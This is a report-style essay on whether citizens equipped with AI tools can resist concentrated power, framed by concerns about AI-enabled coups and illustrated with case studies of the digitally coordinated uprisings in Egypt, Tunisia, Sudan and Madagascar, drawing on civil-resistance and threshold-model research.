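# Will AI-Empowered Citizens Check Concentrated Power or Hand It to New Rulers?

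## How citizens check rulers, and what AI might change

Power concentration means that a small group gains the ability to make a society's main decisions and nobody else can stop or remove it. Elections and courts exist partly to prevent this. A more basic safeguard is that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that safeguard by doing these people's work. But AI tools are also spreading among the public, and some people hope that AI-empowered citizens (those who use such tools to inform themselves, organise, bargain and watch those in power) will be able to push back. The question is whether that hope is sound, or whether these citizens would bring down one set of rulers only to end up under another.

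Leaders depend on other people's labour, and *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could end that dependence. Large undertakings need large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to persuade those people that the undertaking is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. In the extreme case, a small group could seize power in an AI-enabled coup, relying on AI in place of human supporters. If machines come to do all the economic and military work, citizens will have no labour to withhold and no force to set against the state, so strikes and uprisings "won't have any bite".

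The same profile also gives reasons for the opposite view. If AI companies go on competing for customers, the public may keep getting smarter models, which could narrow the gap in ability between ordinary people and the powerful. AI might also make it easier to pool people's preferences, and 80,000 Hours includes tools that help people reason and coordinate in its list of possible remedies. The outcome depends first on whether a greater ability to organise leads to lasting power at all, and then largely on how good the public's AI is compared with the government's. No population has yet risen against a government that runs on AI, but since 2011 there have been many digitally coordinated uprisings, meaning mass protests against a government that people called and organised largely through phones, social media or chat platforms. These provide some evidence on the first question, because they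 too followed ordinary people suddenly gaining an easy new way to act together.

### Pillars of support

The standard account of how unarmed people can defeat an armed government comes from Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent struggle. His handbook *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993) argues that a dictator's power has six sources: authority (people's belief that they ought to obey), human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habit and ideology, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). All six depend on other people's cooperation, including sanctions, because someone has to make the arrests.

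Robert Helvey, a retired US Army officer who learned the theory from Sharp, made it more concrete in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004). Helvey contrasted a monolithic picture of power, a fixed pyramid whose top may change hands, with a pluralistic one, in which power sits throughout society and the ruler has only as much as people supply. People supply it through what Helvey called pillars of support, the institutions and groups whose cooperation a ruler needs, such as the police, the army, the civil service, the media, business, youth groups, workers and religious bodies.

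Some pillars withdraw their support from a ruler more easily than others. Police officers usually live among the people they police, while soldiers often have their own housing, shops and schools. The governments of Burma in 1988 and China in 1989 brought in army units from outside the area to crush protests because they trusted them more than the local police and militia. Not every ruler needs every pillar. Helvey observed that a government with a nationalised oil industry depends less on its people for taxes, a modest example of the independence that AI might give to rulers generally.

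A protest therefore works mainly through its effect on the people who serve the ruler. The crowd can rarely remove a ruler by itself, but it can bring about defection, in which members of a pillar of support refuse to go on obeying or helping. The usual example is Serbia in 2000. Slobodan Milošević had tried to steal an election, and protesters filled the square by the parliament. Commanders ordered the police to fire, but the police pretended not to hear. In the lecture *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, the Harvard political scientist Chenoweth (2025) adds that activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies heard the order, saw that nothing happened, and knew they had won. The army also stayed out. Helvey attributed this partly to self-interest, since the movement was plainly winning and military men wanted a place under the next government.

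*Why Civil Resistance Works*, an influential 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, gives two reasons why an unarmed crowd can have this effect on armed men. Soldiers and officials are more likely to fear the political and personal consequences of shooting people who pose no threat, and violence against such people tends to turn others against the government that ordered it. Changing sides is also less dangerous when the opposition is unlikely to kill defectors. Sharp advised movements against asking soldiers to mutiny straight away, since the penalty might be death. He instead recommended "disguised disobedience", such as aiming over demonstrators' heads, failing to find wanted people, and losing files.

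The evidence supports the general idea, with an important qualification. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces defect. But in *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found that earlier results on whether nonviolence causes defection were limited and mixed, and suspected that researchers had been lumping different acts together. When they separated these acts, they found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to set off large shifts of loyalty, in the form of shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support, while desertion and outright side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns. So when a peaceful campaign succeeds, the army has typically stood aside, and it still has its officers, its weapons and its own interests afterward.

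Rulers can also prepare for disobedience, though researchers disagree about how well this works. Peace Science Digest, summarising research on governments that divide their security forces into specialised branches, reports that in an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign falls from 76% to 14% as that division goes from minimal to moderate. Dahl found instead that defection was more likely where a ruler had used a broad set of measures to guard against coups. Kingma Neu (2018), whose research concerns armies during and after uprisings, explains that promoting officers for loyalty, setting factions against each other and building rival forces all damage the army's ability to do its job, which officers resent. Both findings could be right if dividing up the work keeps forces obedient but weakening the army does not. On either view, rulers need the cooperation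 of particular people in particular jobs, so Sharp's "consent" is misleading if it suggests the consent of the public. Helvey conceded that minorities have often oppressed majorities.

### How a crowd forms overnight

People who all want a ruler gone may still not protest, because each would be safe only in a large crowd and can't be sure the others will join. The philosopher Kurtulmuş, in *Learning From The Enemies Of Freedom*, illustrates this with a game devised by the political scientist Barry Weingast. A ruler has violated the rights of two groups, and each must decide whether to resist. If both do, the ruler falls and each group gets a payoff of 7. If neither does, each gets 2. A group that resists alone gets 1, and the ruler stays. Resisting is the better choice only if the other group also resists, so each group's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Even if both hate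 the ruler, they need to know this about each other, and each needs to know that the other knows it.

Chinese censorship follows this logic closely. Kurtulmuş recounts that the authorities leave up much criticism of officials and policies, and concentrate on removing information that might lead people to act together. Because the government is well informed, this choice is decent indirect evidence that it fears communication among citizens more than their low opinion of it.

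The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model extends the idea from two groups to a whole crowd and explains the suddenness. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. The threshold is low for someone who is angry and has little to lose, and high for someone who has a good job and dreads arrest. Granovetter asked readers to imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would protest alone, because everyone else would need at least two others to join first.

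The two crowds are almost identical, and no opinion poll would tell them apart. In general, if $r(t)$ is the share of people who have joined by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t)),$$

and the crowd stops growing where $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a narrow spread, only about six people in 100 end up joining. As the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average person is exactly as cautious as before.

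Phones and social media can change both how many people see a protest and how readily they join it. The simple model assumes that everyone can react to everyone else, which Granovetter admitted is often wrong. The Watts riot of 1965 in Los Angeles, for instance, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days and a wide area. Live video and a shared hashtag bring a city closer to the model by helping people see how many others have joined. They can also lower thresholds, since a call to meet on Friday at noon is easy to send and lets people judge the turnout before they risk anything. Neither effect requires anyone to become angrier, so people can hold the same grievances for years and then fill the streets within a week. The same technology can also raise thresholds. During the protests against the coup in Myanmar, according to Chenoweth, the regime kept the internet off to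 prevent organising and switched it back on when there was news of an atrocity it wanted people to see.

Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, and it assumes that people always act at exactly their threshold. When Macy and Evtushenko let the simulated people err a little, about 3% of the time on average in one version, most of the unpredictability went away, because an occasional person joined early and kept the chain going. The same errors could start a protest in a group that otherwise had too few instigators, which they suggest may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that spread through the Arab world from late 2010. The outcome in Granovetter's example of 100 imaginary people is therefore so sensitive to small changes partly because the example leaves no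 room for error. Even so, a crowd's size is a poor guide to how its members felt the day before.

*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) criticises cascade models of this sort, but notes that they were among the most popular explanations of the Arab Spring. Their main defect for the present question is that they explain only how many people join a protest. Granovetter's calculation leaves out the army, the government and any successor. People in his model choose only whether to join, and he remarked that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics. A crowd may therefore contain liberals, Islamists, trade unionists and disappointed officers who agree only that the ruler should go, and who no longer have a shared goal once he has fled.

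### Telling the outcomes apart

Sharp argued that a coup merely lets another clique take over, without changing how power is divided between the population and the elite. Sharp also warned that after any collapse, some people will see a chance to become "the new masters". The handbook's examples include the Jacobins and Napoleon, the Bolsheviks, and Iran's ayatollahs.

Kingma Neu's work suggests that how an army defects affects who takes power afterward. In Mali in 1991, the army turned on President Moussa Traoré as a whole, arrested him, and set up a council of 17 officers to run the transition. Civilians gained a role only because the opposition forced the officers to include them. In Bangladesh in 1990, junior officers defected while their seniors stayed loyal to the president, Hussain Muhammad Ershad. The army was then too divided to take charge, and a civilian government followed. Two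 countries prove little, but they illustrate how the defection that lets an uprising succeed can also give others control of the outcome.

An uprising can end in four ways that matter here:

- The government survives: those whom the protesters challenged remain in office, with or without concessions.
- Democratic transition: a government that citizens cannot vote out gives way to one that they can.
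- Restored autocracy: the ruler or the first new government falls, but unaccountable rule returns.
- Capture: power passes to a new group that the protesters did not choose and that citizens cannot remove.

Three questions help determine which of these has happened, whatever the new rulers call themselves. The first is whether there was a free election, in which opponents could stand and the winner took office. Voting alone is weak evidence, since Sharp notes that opposition candidates won in Burma in 1990 and in Nigeria in 1993, and the rulers disregarded the results. The second is whether the armed forces are commanded by a civilian government that answers to voters or by officers who answer to one another. The third is whether citizens can remove the new rulers by a procedure those rulers do not control.

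An old party that wins a free election has not captured power as long as voters can remove it at the next one, even if protesters detest it and their own candidates lose badly. Even a large crowd of protesters may be a minority of voters, and most of them asked for a system in which they can lose.

Some cases do not fit these categories neatly. A junta drawn from the fallen ruler's own army could count as restored autocracy or as capture, and knowing who commands whom is more informative than the label. Some governments that faced uprisings had won elections, so "transition" does not fit, and what matters is whether elections still work afterwards. Every verdict also needs a date, because a country may pass all three tests two years after an uprising and fail them after ten.

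### The choice of cases

The cases are protests in eight countries: Egypt and Tunisia from 2011, Sudan in 2019, Madagascar in 2025, Bangladesh in 2024, Nepal in 2025, Iran from 2022 and Kenya from 2024. All relied heavily on digital coordination but ended differently, which makes it possible to ask why some ended better than others. Kenya is also included because protesters there already had AI tools.

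These eight uprisings can show, step by step, how a crowd's victory led to a particular government and who made the decisive moves. They were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often each outcome occurs. All eight involved phones, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of phones. The selection also leaves out protests that never got going, like Granovetter's second crowd, whose lone protester would not have made the news.

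Such cases can also mislead about cause. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models revolutionary vanguards, small groups that use violence to stir up a wider revolt, and finds that they become active only in societies where people are already prepared to take part. Vanguards and mass uprisings would then appear together even if the vanguards had achieved nothing. Organisers may likewise build a protest app, or a chatbot that explains a tax bill, where the public is already prepared to use it. That possibility is hard to exclude when protesters have made notable use of AI in only one country.

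## Egypt and Tunisia after 2011: two routes back to autocracy

In early 2011 Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak in eighteen days, and two and a half years later the army was back in charge. Tunisians, whose uprising started the Arab Spring, had a working democracy for most of a decade before an elected president dismantled it. Protesters in both countries used Facebook and Twitter, so the platforms alone cannot explain why the countries took different paths.

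### The first day in Egypt

In *Launching Revolution*, the political scientists Clarke and Kocak argue that Facebook and Twitter helped Egypt's first protest succeed, alongside other causes. The organisers found their largest audience on a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said", named after a young man from Alexandria whom two policemen killed in June 2010. Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, set up the page and soon asked a blogger, Abdel Rahman Mansour, to help run it. They stayed anonymous, avoided party politics and wrote about police abuse. By the end of 2010 Mansour counted 250,000 followers, most of them middle-class people who had never been politically active.

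A much smaller group, the 6 April Youth, had the experience that these followers lacked. It grew out of a failed protest in 2008 and also recruited through Facebook. Its leaders assumed that informers had joined the online group, so they held weekly meetings around the country and kept a database of members they had come to trust. In December 2010 Ghonim and one of these leaders, Ahmed Maher, agreed to call a protest for 25 January, a public holiday honouring the police. After Tunisia's president fled in mid-January, the organisers widened their demands to include relief from poverty, an end to the long state of emergency and a two-term limit for presidents, but they did not yet demand that Mubarak leave office.

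About 30,000 people protested on 25 January, in a country where protests rarely drew more than 1,000. A few earlier actions had been larger. In 2007, 55,000 members of a tax collectors' union went on strike, and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement and Egypt's strongest opposition group, could turn out tens of thousands. None of these set off a wave of protests. Clarke and Kocak think the 25 January protest did so partly because it happened in many cities at once and seemed to have no leader, so onlookers thought it reflected the feeling of the country rather than the project of one group.

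For evidence they interviewed 33 activists, collected about 524,000 tweets that carried the hashtag #jan25, and used two surveys, one of 1,219 Egyptians in general and one of 1,048 people who had joined the uprising. They identify three mechanisms:

- **Recruitment.** Of the surveyed participants, 48% first heard of the protest through Facebook, against 31% who heard face to face.
- **Planning.** The day before, the organisers posted a starting time, four sites in Cairo, sites in six other cities, slogans and the phone numbers of lawyers. One organiser reached a Cairo site to find 2,000 to 4,000 people there ahead of time, most of them strangers.
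- **Live updates.** Far fewer people used Twitter, but marchers could learn from it where others were heading. The plan did not mention Tahrir Square in central Cairo. Before 1 p.m. about 2% of the tweets from Egypt mentioned the square, and after that 12% did. By late afternoon marches from at least four parts of the city had met there.

The survey of participants used snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit further respondents, so it probably includes too many well-connected people. People who followed an activist page may also have been ready to protest without it. Clarke and Kocak limit their claim to 25 January, grant that Tunisia's example and ordinary conversation mattered too, and say that nobody can know whether the organisers would have managed without Facebook.

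Their study bears on a long-running dispute over social media's role in the Arab Spring. Early accounts described "Facebook revolutions", and Philip Howard and colleagues argued that social media played a central part, while Marc Lynch found it surprisingly hard to show that the platforms had directly caused anything. Events in Egypt contradict the strong version of the first view. The government blocked Twitter on the first evening and later the whole internet, yet the crowds grew from about 30,000 on 25 January to more than a million on 11 February. Activists went back to older ways of organising, and the blackout may even have spread the protests to more neighbourhoods.

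But the events of the first day suggest that social media did matter. Social media use predicted who took part on 25 January better than use of any other information source, and people came to the listed places at roughly the listed time. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, the page helped to find early joiners and bring them onto the street at the same time, which gave more cautious people something to join. That probably helped determine when the uprising came, and may have determined whether it came at all that year, but it could not determine what the army would do or who would govern afterwards.

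### What the army did

On 28 January the crowds overwhelmed the police, who withdrew from the streets, and protesters occupied Tahrir Square. Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the people. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the generals' highest body, met without Mubarak. He resigned the next day, and the council took power.

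This was the mild kind of defection that Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates found to be typical of nonviolent campaigns. The army stood aside as a whole, with its ranks and weapons intact. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks democracy, the military has played a central role in governing Egypt since 1952, when a group of officers overthrew the monarchy. The generals kept their own position by dropping Mubarak. Firing on the crowd would have tested the obedience of conscripts and tied the army's future to a president in his eighties.

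The people who had planned the 25 January protest were much worse placed. They had an enormous audience but no party. They had started the protest without steering it towards a particular goal, which helped at first because people could join without approving of anyone's programme. Later, it meant that nobody could negotiate for the crowd or promise the generals that it would go home. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci considers this weakness typical of protests that grow quickly online.

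The Brotherhood, by contrast, had existed since 1928 and had branches, charities and disciplined members who could canvass a district. In a CSIS interview, *Egypt's Counterrevolution and the Return to Tyranny*, Killian Clarke, who co-wrote the Facebook study, describes a tacit agreement between the Brotherhood and the generals, who for the moment both wanted elections soon and people off the streets. Puddington, in *The Arab Uprisings and Their Global Repercussions*, notes that observers found the 2011 voting competitive and credible, which was new for Egypt. The Brotherhood's party won nearly half the seats in parliament, and ultraconservative Islamists won about a quarter. The list closest to the young organisers of 25 January won fewer than a dozen of the 498 seats.

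In June 2012 the Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi narrowly won the presidency against Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister. Many secular revolutionaries voted for Morsi because they thought Shafik was worse. Egypt came somewhat close to a democratic transition. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, called the presidential election "flawed but competitive" in its *Freedom in the World Report 2013* (2013). But Egypt's constitutional court had ordered the dissolution of the elected parliament, and Morsi forced through a new constitution amid bitter dispute. The constitution required the defence minister to be an officer and kept the military budget away from parliament, so the country never passed the test of civilian command.

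### Why Mubarak's opponents backed a coup

Many who had marched against Mubarak in 2011 marched again in June 2013, this time to ask the army to remove the president they had helped to elect. *Political Elites and Egypt's Counterrevolution* (Clarke 2025), a chapter of *Return of Tyranny*, draws on about 100 interviews with Egyptian politicians and activists to explain how this happened. Clarke calls the outcome a counterrevolution, meaning that a version of the old regime returned after a successful revolution.

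The argument is that the revolutionaries of 2011 had leverage even without weapons, because they could threaten to fill the streets again and had some backing from Washington. Clarke told CSIS that when the generals promoted a document that would have given them powers above the constitution, the coalition protested again and the generals retreated. An unarmed movement can evidently restrain an army for a while, as long as its members are willing to turn out together.

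Morsi used up this leverage within a year. Any president in his position had to satisfy the old regime's officers and officials, the secular half of the revolutionary coalition, and a public that expected life to improve. What pleased one group often angered another. Morsi tried hard to placate the army and decided that the Brotherhood could govern without the secularists. In November 2012 he decreed that the courts could not overturn his decisions, which gave his former allies good reason to fear a new dictatorship. Meanwhile the economy declined, and power cuts and labour disputes continued. The US government sent mixed signals throughout, and according to Clarke, Morsi heard only the encouraging ones.

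A campaign called Tamarod ("rebellion") collected signatures for President Morsi's removal and called mass protests for 30 June 2013. The defence minister, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, deposed Morsi on 3 July. Clarke found that Tamarod had real public support, though it also had links to the security services and took their money. Some commentators had gone further and concluded that the services invented the whole movement. Clarke's record of protests shows that much of the unrest began before Morsi took office.

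In a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies* (2025), Clarke describes two groups among those supporters. One wanted the army to rule and end the disorder. The other wanted to repeat 2011, with the officers removing a president, governing briefly and holding fresh elections, preferably without the Brotherhood. When Clarke pressed members of the second group, they admitted that this had always been a bit naive. Liberal politicians were among the first to call for the army. Clarke attributes this to their weakness, since they had long felt squeezed between the Islamists, the left and the authoritarian state, and usually sided with the state.

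In Clarke's data, old regimes have reversed about 30% of democratic revolutions. Asked why these revolutions are so vulnerable, Clarke answered that "they don't have guns". Revolutionaries who win by fighting have their own army to protect the new government, but those who win through protest have to govern alongside the old army, with only the crowd to protect them. By the summer of 2013, Egypt's revolutionary crowd had split, and half of it supported the army.

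Clarke thinks this was avoidable. Had Morsi shared real power with the secularists, the old coalition could have come out against a coup, as crowds did in Burkina Faso in 2015, when they reversed one within a week. Egyptians could also have checked Morsi through the coming parliamentary elections, in which the Brotherhood, by then very unpopular, might have done badly. This part of the argument is harder to establish because Clarke spoke mainly to members of the elite, and most of the leading Islamists were in prison, so the Brotherhood's side comes largely from exiles. Secular politicians who had supported a coup also had an interest in telling an interviewer that Morsi left them no choice. There is good evidence that the split removed the main obstacle to a coup, but weaker evidence that unity would have been enough to prevent one, since the army had decades of practice at governing and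 friends in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The people who expected fresh elections under neutral officers did not get them. In August 2013 security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in a single day while clearing their protest camps. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2015* (2015) describes mass trials of Brotherhood members, surveillance of electronic communications, and a constitutional referendum in which the authorities prevented any organised campaign for a "no" vote. Sisi became president in 2014 and still governs. The repression soon reached secular activists too. According to Freedom House, police have arrested people simply for joining political groups formed on social media, and the blogger Alaa Abdel Fattah, one of the best-known voices of 2011, had spent most of 12 years in prison by the time he was pardoned. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*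 (2026) notes that critics said the 2025 parliamentary elections lacked genuine competition. Egypt is a restored autocracy in the terms set out earlier, because the military, which had backed Mubarak, removed him and later took power itself.

### Tunisia's bargain

Tunisia came close to the same crisis that summer. Its Islamist party, Ennahda, had won the first free election in 2011 and led the government. In 2013 gunmen assassinated two left-wing politicians, and large crowds demanded that the government resign and the elected assembly dissolve. Some in the opposition openly admired what had just happened in Egypt.

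Tunisia's army, unlike Egypt's, was small and had never governed, so the opposition had no obvious general to call on. Tunisia also had organisations, older than the uprising, that both sides had to take seriously. The most important was the Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), which could bring the economy to a halt and whose local branches had helped spread the protests of 2010 and 2011. Together with the bar association, the employers' federation and the Human Rights League, it got the parties to negotiate and pressed them to agree on a timetable. In January 2014 Ennahda's leaders, who had recently seen the Egyptian army overthrow the Brotherhood, handed the government to a cabinet without party ties. The assembly passed a new constitution the same month. The four organisations received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015.

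Tunisians then elected a new parliament and president in late 2014. Ennahda lost to a party that included figures from the old regime, and it accepted the result. Freedom House (2015) moved Tunisia into its "Free" category, which no other Arab Spring country had reached. By the three tests, this was a real democratic transition. Membership organisations secured it because they could make a deal and hold their own people to it, which a Facebook page with a quarter of a million followers cannot do.

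The deal held for seven years. Corruption and economic hardship continued, and many people came to despise the parties. In 2019 voters elected Kais Saied, a law lecturer with no party. On 25 July 2021 Saied invoked emergency powers, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, while soldiers blocked its gates. Crowds celebrated in the streets that night, and the UGTT at first gave cautious support. Paliokosta (2025), in *From Hope to Backsliding in Tunisia*, calls Saied's actions a self-coup, in which an elected leader seizes powers that belong to other institutions. Under the 2014 constitution a constitutional court should have ruled on such an emergency, but the court did not exist because the parties had never agreed on its judges. In 2022 Saied dissolved parliament and introduced a constitution that strengthened the presidency.

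In Egypt, an army that had never submitted to civilians took power back by force. In Tunisia, a freely elected leader used the power of the state to end democracy from within, and a bargain between parties and unions had done little to prevent this. Many citizens in both countries welcomed the person who ended their new democracy, because it had disappointed them and they trusted him to fix it. Better tools for organising would not obviously have helped, since these people already had ways to act together.

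### How far each country fell

Figures for the years before the uprisings use an older scale, from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). Daily News Egypt's *Egypt 'not free,' says US report* gives the last ratings from before Mubarak's fall, when Tunisia's was slightly worse than Egypt's. The peaks come from the Washington Institute's *Political Rights and Civil Liberties in the Middle East*, and the latest scores from Freedom House's *Egypt* and *Tunisia*. The last row comes from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), which relies on ratings by thousands of country experts.

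| Measure | Egypt | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, 2011 edition (1 best, 7 worst) | 5.5 | 6 |
| Freedom House at its peak (out of 100) | 41, in 2012 | 79, in 2015 |
| Freedom House, latest (out of 100) | 18 | 42 |
| V-Dem liberal democracy index, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The old ratings do not convert into the 100-point scores, but the Washington Institute reports that by 2022 Egypt's score had fallen below its level before the Arab Spring. By this measure, Egyptians were less free than under Mubarak. Tunisia has kept some of its gains. Freedom House rated it "Not Free" under the old dictator and rates it "Partly Free" today, and the gap between the two countries' V-Dem scores is much larger than either score's margin of error.

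Tunisia's Freedom House score has fallen fairly steadily over many years. It dropped nine points in 2016 and 2017, before Saied took office, partly because elections were postponed and unelected people gained influence. It then went from 64 in 2021 to 56, 51, 44 and 42 in the following years. Most importantly for this report, Tunisians can no longer remove their ruler. The total score partly hides this because it also counts freedoms they still have to some degree, such as joining a union or practising their religion. Freedom House gives Tunisia 0 out of 4 for whether its leader came to power through a free and fair election, and 0 out of 4 for whether the opposition has a realistic chance of winning one.

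In 2025 Tunisian courts sentenced dozens of opposition politicians and other critics in mass trials, with one defendant receiving 45 years. Another court sentenced a man to death for social media posts that called for protests, but Saied pardoned him. The UGTT, under growing pressure from the state, held a large rally in August and in December called a general strike for January 2026. At the end of the year, a dispute over the union's leadership left the strike in doubt.

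## Sudan in 2019 and Madagascar in 2025: soldiers take power after the protests

The young Egyptians who called the protest of January 2011 had a huge audience but no organisation that could bargain with the generals. Sudan's protesters in 2019 had such an organisation and got further, but soldiers took back sole power two and a half years after the president fell, and a year and a half later they were at war with each other. In Madagascar, a movement formed online within days in September 2025, and a colonel was president before the end of October. Sudan's outcome suggests that poor organisation is not the main reason uprisings end badly.

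### Professionals and neighbours in Sudan

The Sudanese uprising began in December 2018, after the price of bread tripled under Omar al-Bashir, an officer who had seized power in 1989. The Sudanese Professionals Association (SPA), an alliance of unofficial unions of doctors, teachers, lawyers, journalists and others, had been planning a march for a higher minimum wage. It changed the march's demand to Bashir's resignation and soon became the main organiser of the protests.

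The SPA kept most of its leaders' names secret and posted a schedule of marches on Facebook and Twitter. The government blocked the main social media platforms for about two months, but many people used VPNs to get round the block. Women in private Facebook groups, originally set up to ask about men they were interested in, began identifying plain-clothes security agents from photographs. In January 2019 the SPA and the main opposition parties signed a joint programme for a civilian transitional government and formed a coalition, the Forces of Freedom and Change. Unlike Egypt's organisers, Sudan's had therefore agreed on what should replace the ruler before he fell.

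The resistance committees, small groups of neighbours, did much of the organising. Many dated from protests that the security forces had crushed in 2013. They planned local marches that spread the police thinly across Khartoum, and they knew which streets to barricade and which families would hide someone. They also made it easier for cautious people to join, since someone who would not trust a turnout figure on a screen might still follow the people next door.

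On 6 April 2019 huge crowds marched to the army's headquarters in Khartoum and stayed there. The protesters chose the place and the date to appeal to the soldiers, since the army had removed an earlier dictator, Jaafar Nimeiri, on 6 April 1985 after a popular uprising. Security agents attacked the sit-in over the following nights, and some soldiers and junior officers sheltered the protesters or fired back. If the generals had ordered troops to clear the crowd, the troops might have refused or turned on each other. The generals instead removed Bashir, arresting him on 11 April.

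The defence minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Auf, announced that a military council would govern for two years. The protesters stayed where they were, and he resigned the next day. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan replaced him, with Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, better known as Hemedti, as deputy. Hemedti commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) traces the RSF to the militias that rampaged across Darfur in the early 2000s. Bashir had built up the RSF partly to protect himself from his own army, but it did not keep him in power, and Hemedti was now one of the two most powerful men in the country.

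### A massacre and five weeks without internet

At dawn on 3 June 2019, RSF fighters and other security forces attacked the sit-in. Doctors allied with the protesters counted more than 120 dead, while state investigators acknowledged 87. The attackers threw some bodies into the Nile. The authorities cut off mobile internet the same day and almost all other access soon after. Most people stayed offline for about five weeks. One lawyer sued his phone company and won, but the ruling restored service only to him because he had brought the case in his own name.

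The committees went back to leaflets, text messages, graffiti and meetings in people's homes. A general strike closed much of Khartoum for three days. On 30 June, with the internet still off, vast crowds marched in the capital and other cities, and five days later the generals agreed in principle to share power.

Egypt's protests had also grown during a blackout, but Sudan's organisers had to rebuild a movement after a massacre and then get people onto the streets on a set day. They could do this because committee members already knew one another. The shutdown still helped the generals, because much of the footage of the killings reached the public only after internet access returned in July.

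### What the generals agreed to, and how they got out of it

Both sides signed the deal in August 2019. It set up a Sovereign Council of five officers, five civilians and an eleventh member, a civilian whom both sides accepted. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18, after which Sudan would hold elections. A civilian economist, Abdalla Hamdok, became prime minister. The armed forces kept the right to choose the ministers of defence and the interior. The deal gave civilians much more than Egypt's revolutionaries had obtained from their generals, but it still failed the test of civilian command.

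The arrangement weakened over the next two years. The planned legislature never met. The SPA split in 2020 after a dispute over its leadership election, and one faction left the coalition. Hamdok complained that most public revenue lay outside the finance ministry's control, much of it in companies owned by the security forces. Meanwhile, the generals had more and more reason to fear civilian rule. Investigators were looking into the June massacre, a committee was confiscating assets from Bashir's associates, and in August 2021 the cabinet backed sending Bashir to the International Criminal Court over Darfur, where both Burhan and Hemedti had served.

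On 25 October 2021, shortly before a civilian was due to take over as chair of the council, Burhan dissolved the government and had Hamdok arrested. The military shut off the internet again. Hamdok returned to office under a deal with Burhan that most protesters rejected, then resigned in January 2022.

The coup bears on Clarke's argument that a united coalition might have stopped the Egyptian army in 2013. Four days before Burhan seized power, very large crowds marched for civilian rule in Sudan. The resistance committees kept protesting for more than a year after the coup, and security forces killed over a hundred people in that time. The opposition was not fully united, because former rebel leaders and a breakaway part of the coalition had sided with the soldiers. Far more of the original movement opposed this coup than had opposed Egypt's, but the army stayed in power. The committees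 did make it hard for Burhan to govern, because he could not form a civilian cabinet that the public or foreign donors would accept.

In December 2022 the generals again agreed to a civilian transition, which required merging the RSF into the army. The army wanted this done in about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Bashir had divided the armed forces to make himself safer, but once he was gone, neither force had to obey anyone.

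By late November 2026, ABC News reported, the war had killed nearly 60,000 people, displaced some 13 million and pushed parts of the country into famine. Aid groups think the death toll may be much too low. The army retook the capital in 2025 and is now advancing towards Darfur. Senior RSF commanders defect to it almost weekly under an amnesty, bringing hundreds of fighters with them. But *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that the RSF is still making small gains in the south-east while the army moves slowly in the west. At the start of November, the United Nations envoy was still waiting to meet the political bloc allied with the RSF and hoped to do so before Christmas, according to *Sudan Peace Envoy Awaits Paramilitary Talks* (Ncube, 2026). Many members of the resistance committees now run neighbourhood kitchens and clinics.

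Today's defections differ from those of 2019, when soldiers refused to fire on civilians. An RSF commander who changes sides strengthens one army against another, and many Sudanese fear he will escape punishment for crimes in Darfur.

### Eighteen days in Madagascar

People in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, had long put up with water and power cuts that could last twelve hours. In mid-September 2025, two opposition politicians called for protests. A social media page called Gen Z Madagascar, after the generation born between about 1997 and 2012, then became the main hub for the protests and gained more than 100,000 followers in five days. Its emblem was a pirate flag from a Japanese comic, redrawn with a Malagasy hat. TikTok videos about the wealth of President Andry Rajoelina's family made people angry about more than the water and power cuts.

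The protests began on 25 September, and police blocked the way to the square where people meant to gather. Protesters filled other parts of the city, and looters took advantage of the disorder. The United Nations counted at least 22 people killed, some by the security forces and others in the looting. Rajoelina sacked the energy minister, then the whole government, and later appointed a general as prime minister. None of this satisfied the protesters, who by then wanted the president himself to leave and refused to talk while the repression continued. Labour unions joined in, but no organisation comparable to the SPA spoke for the crowd or had a plan for government.

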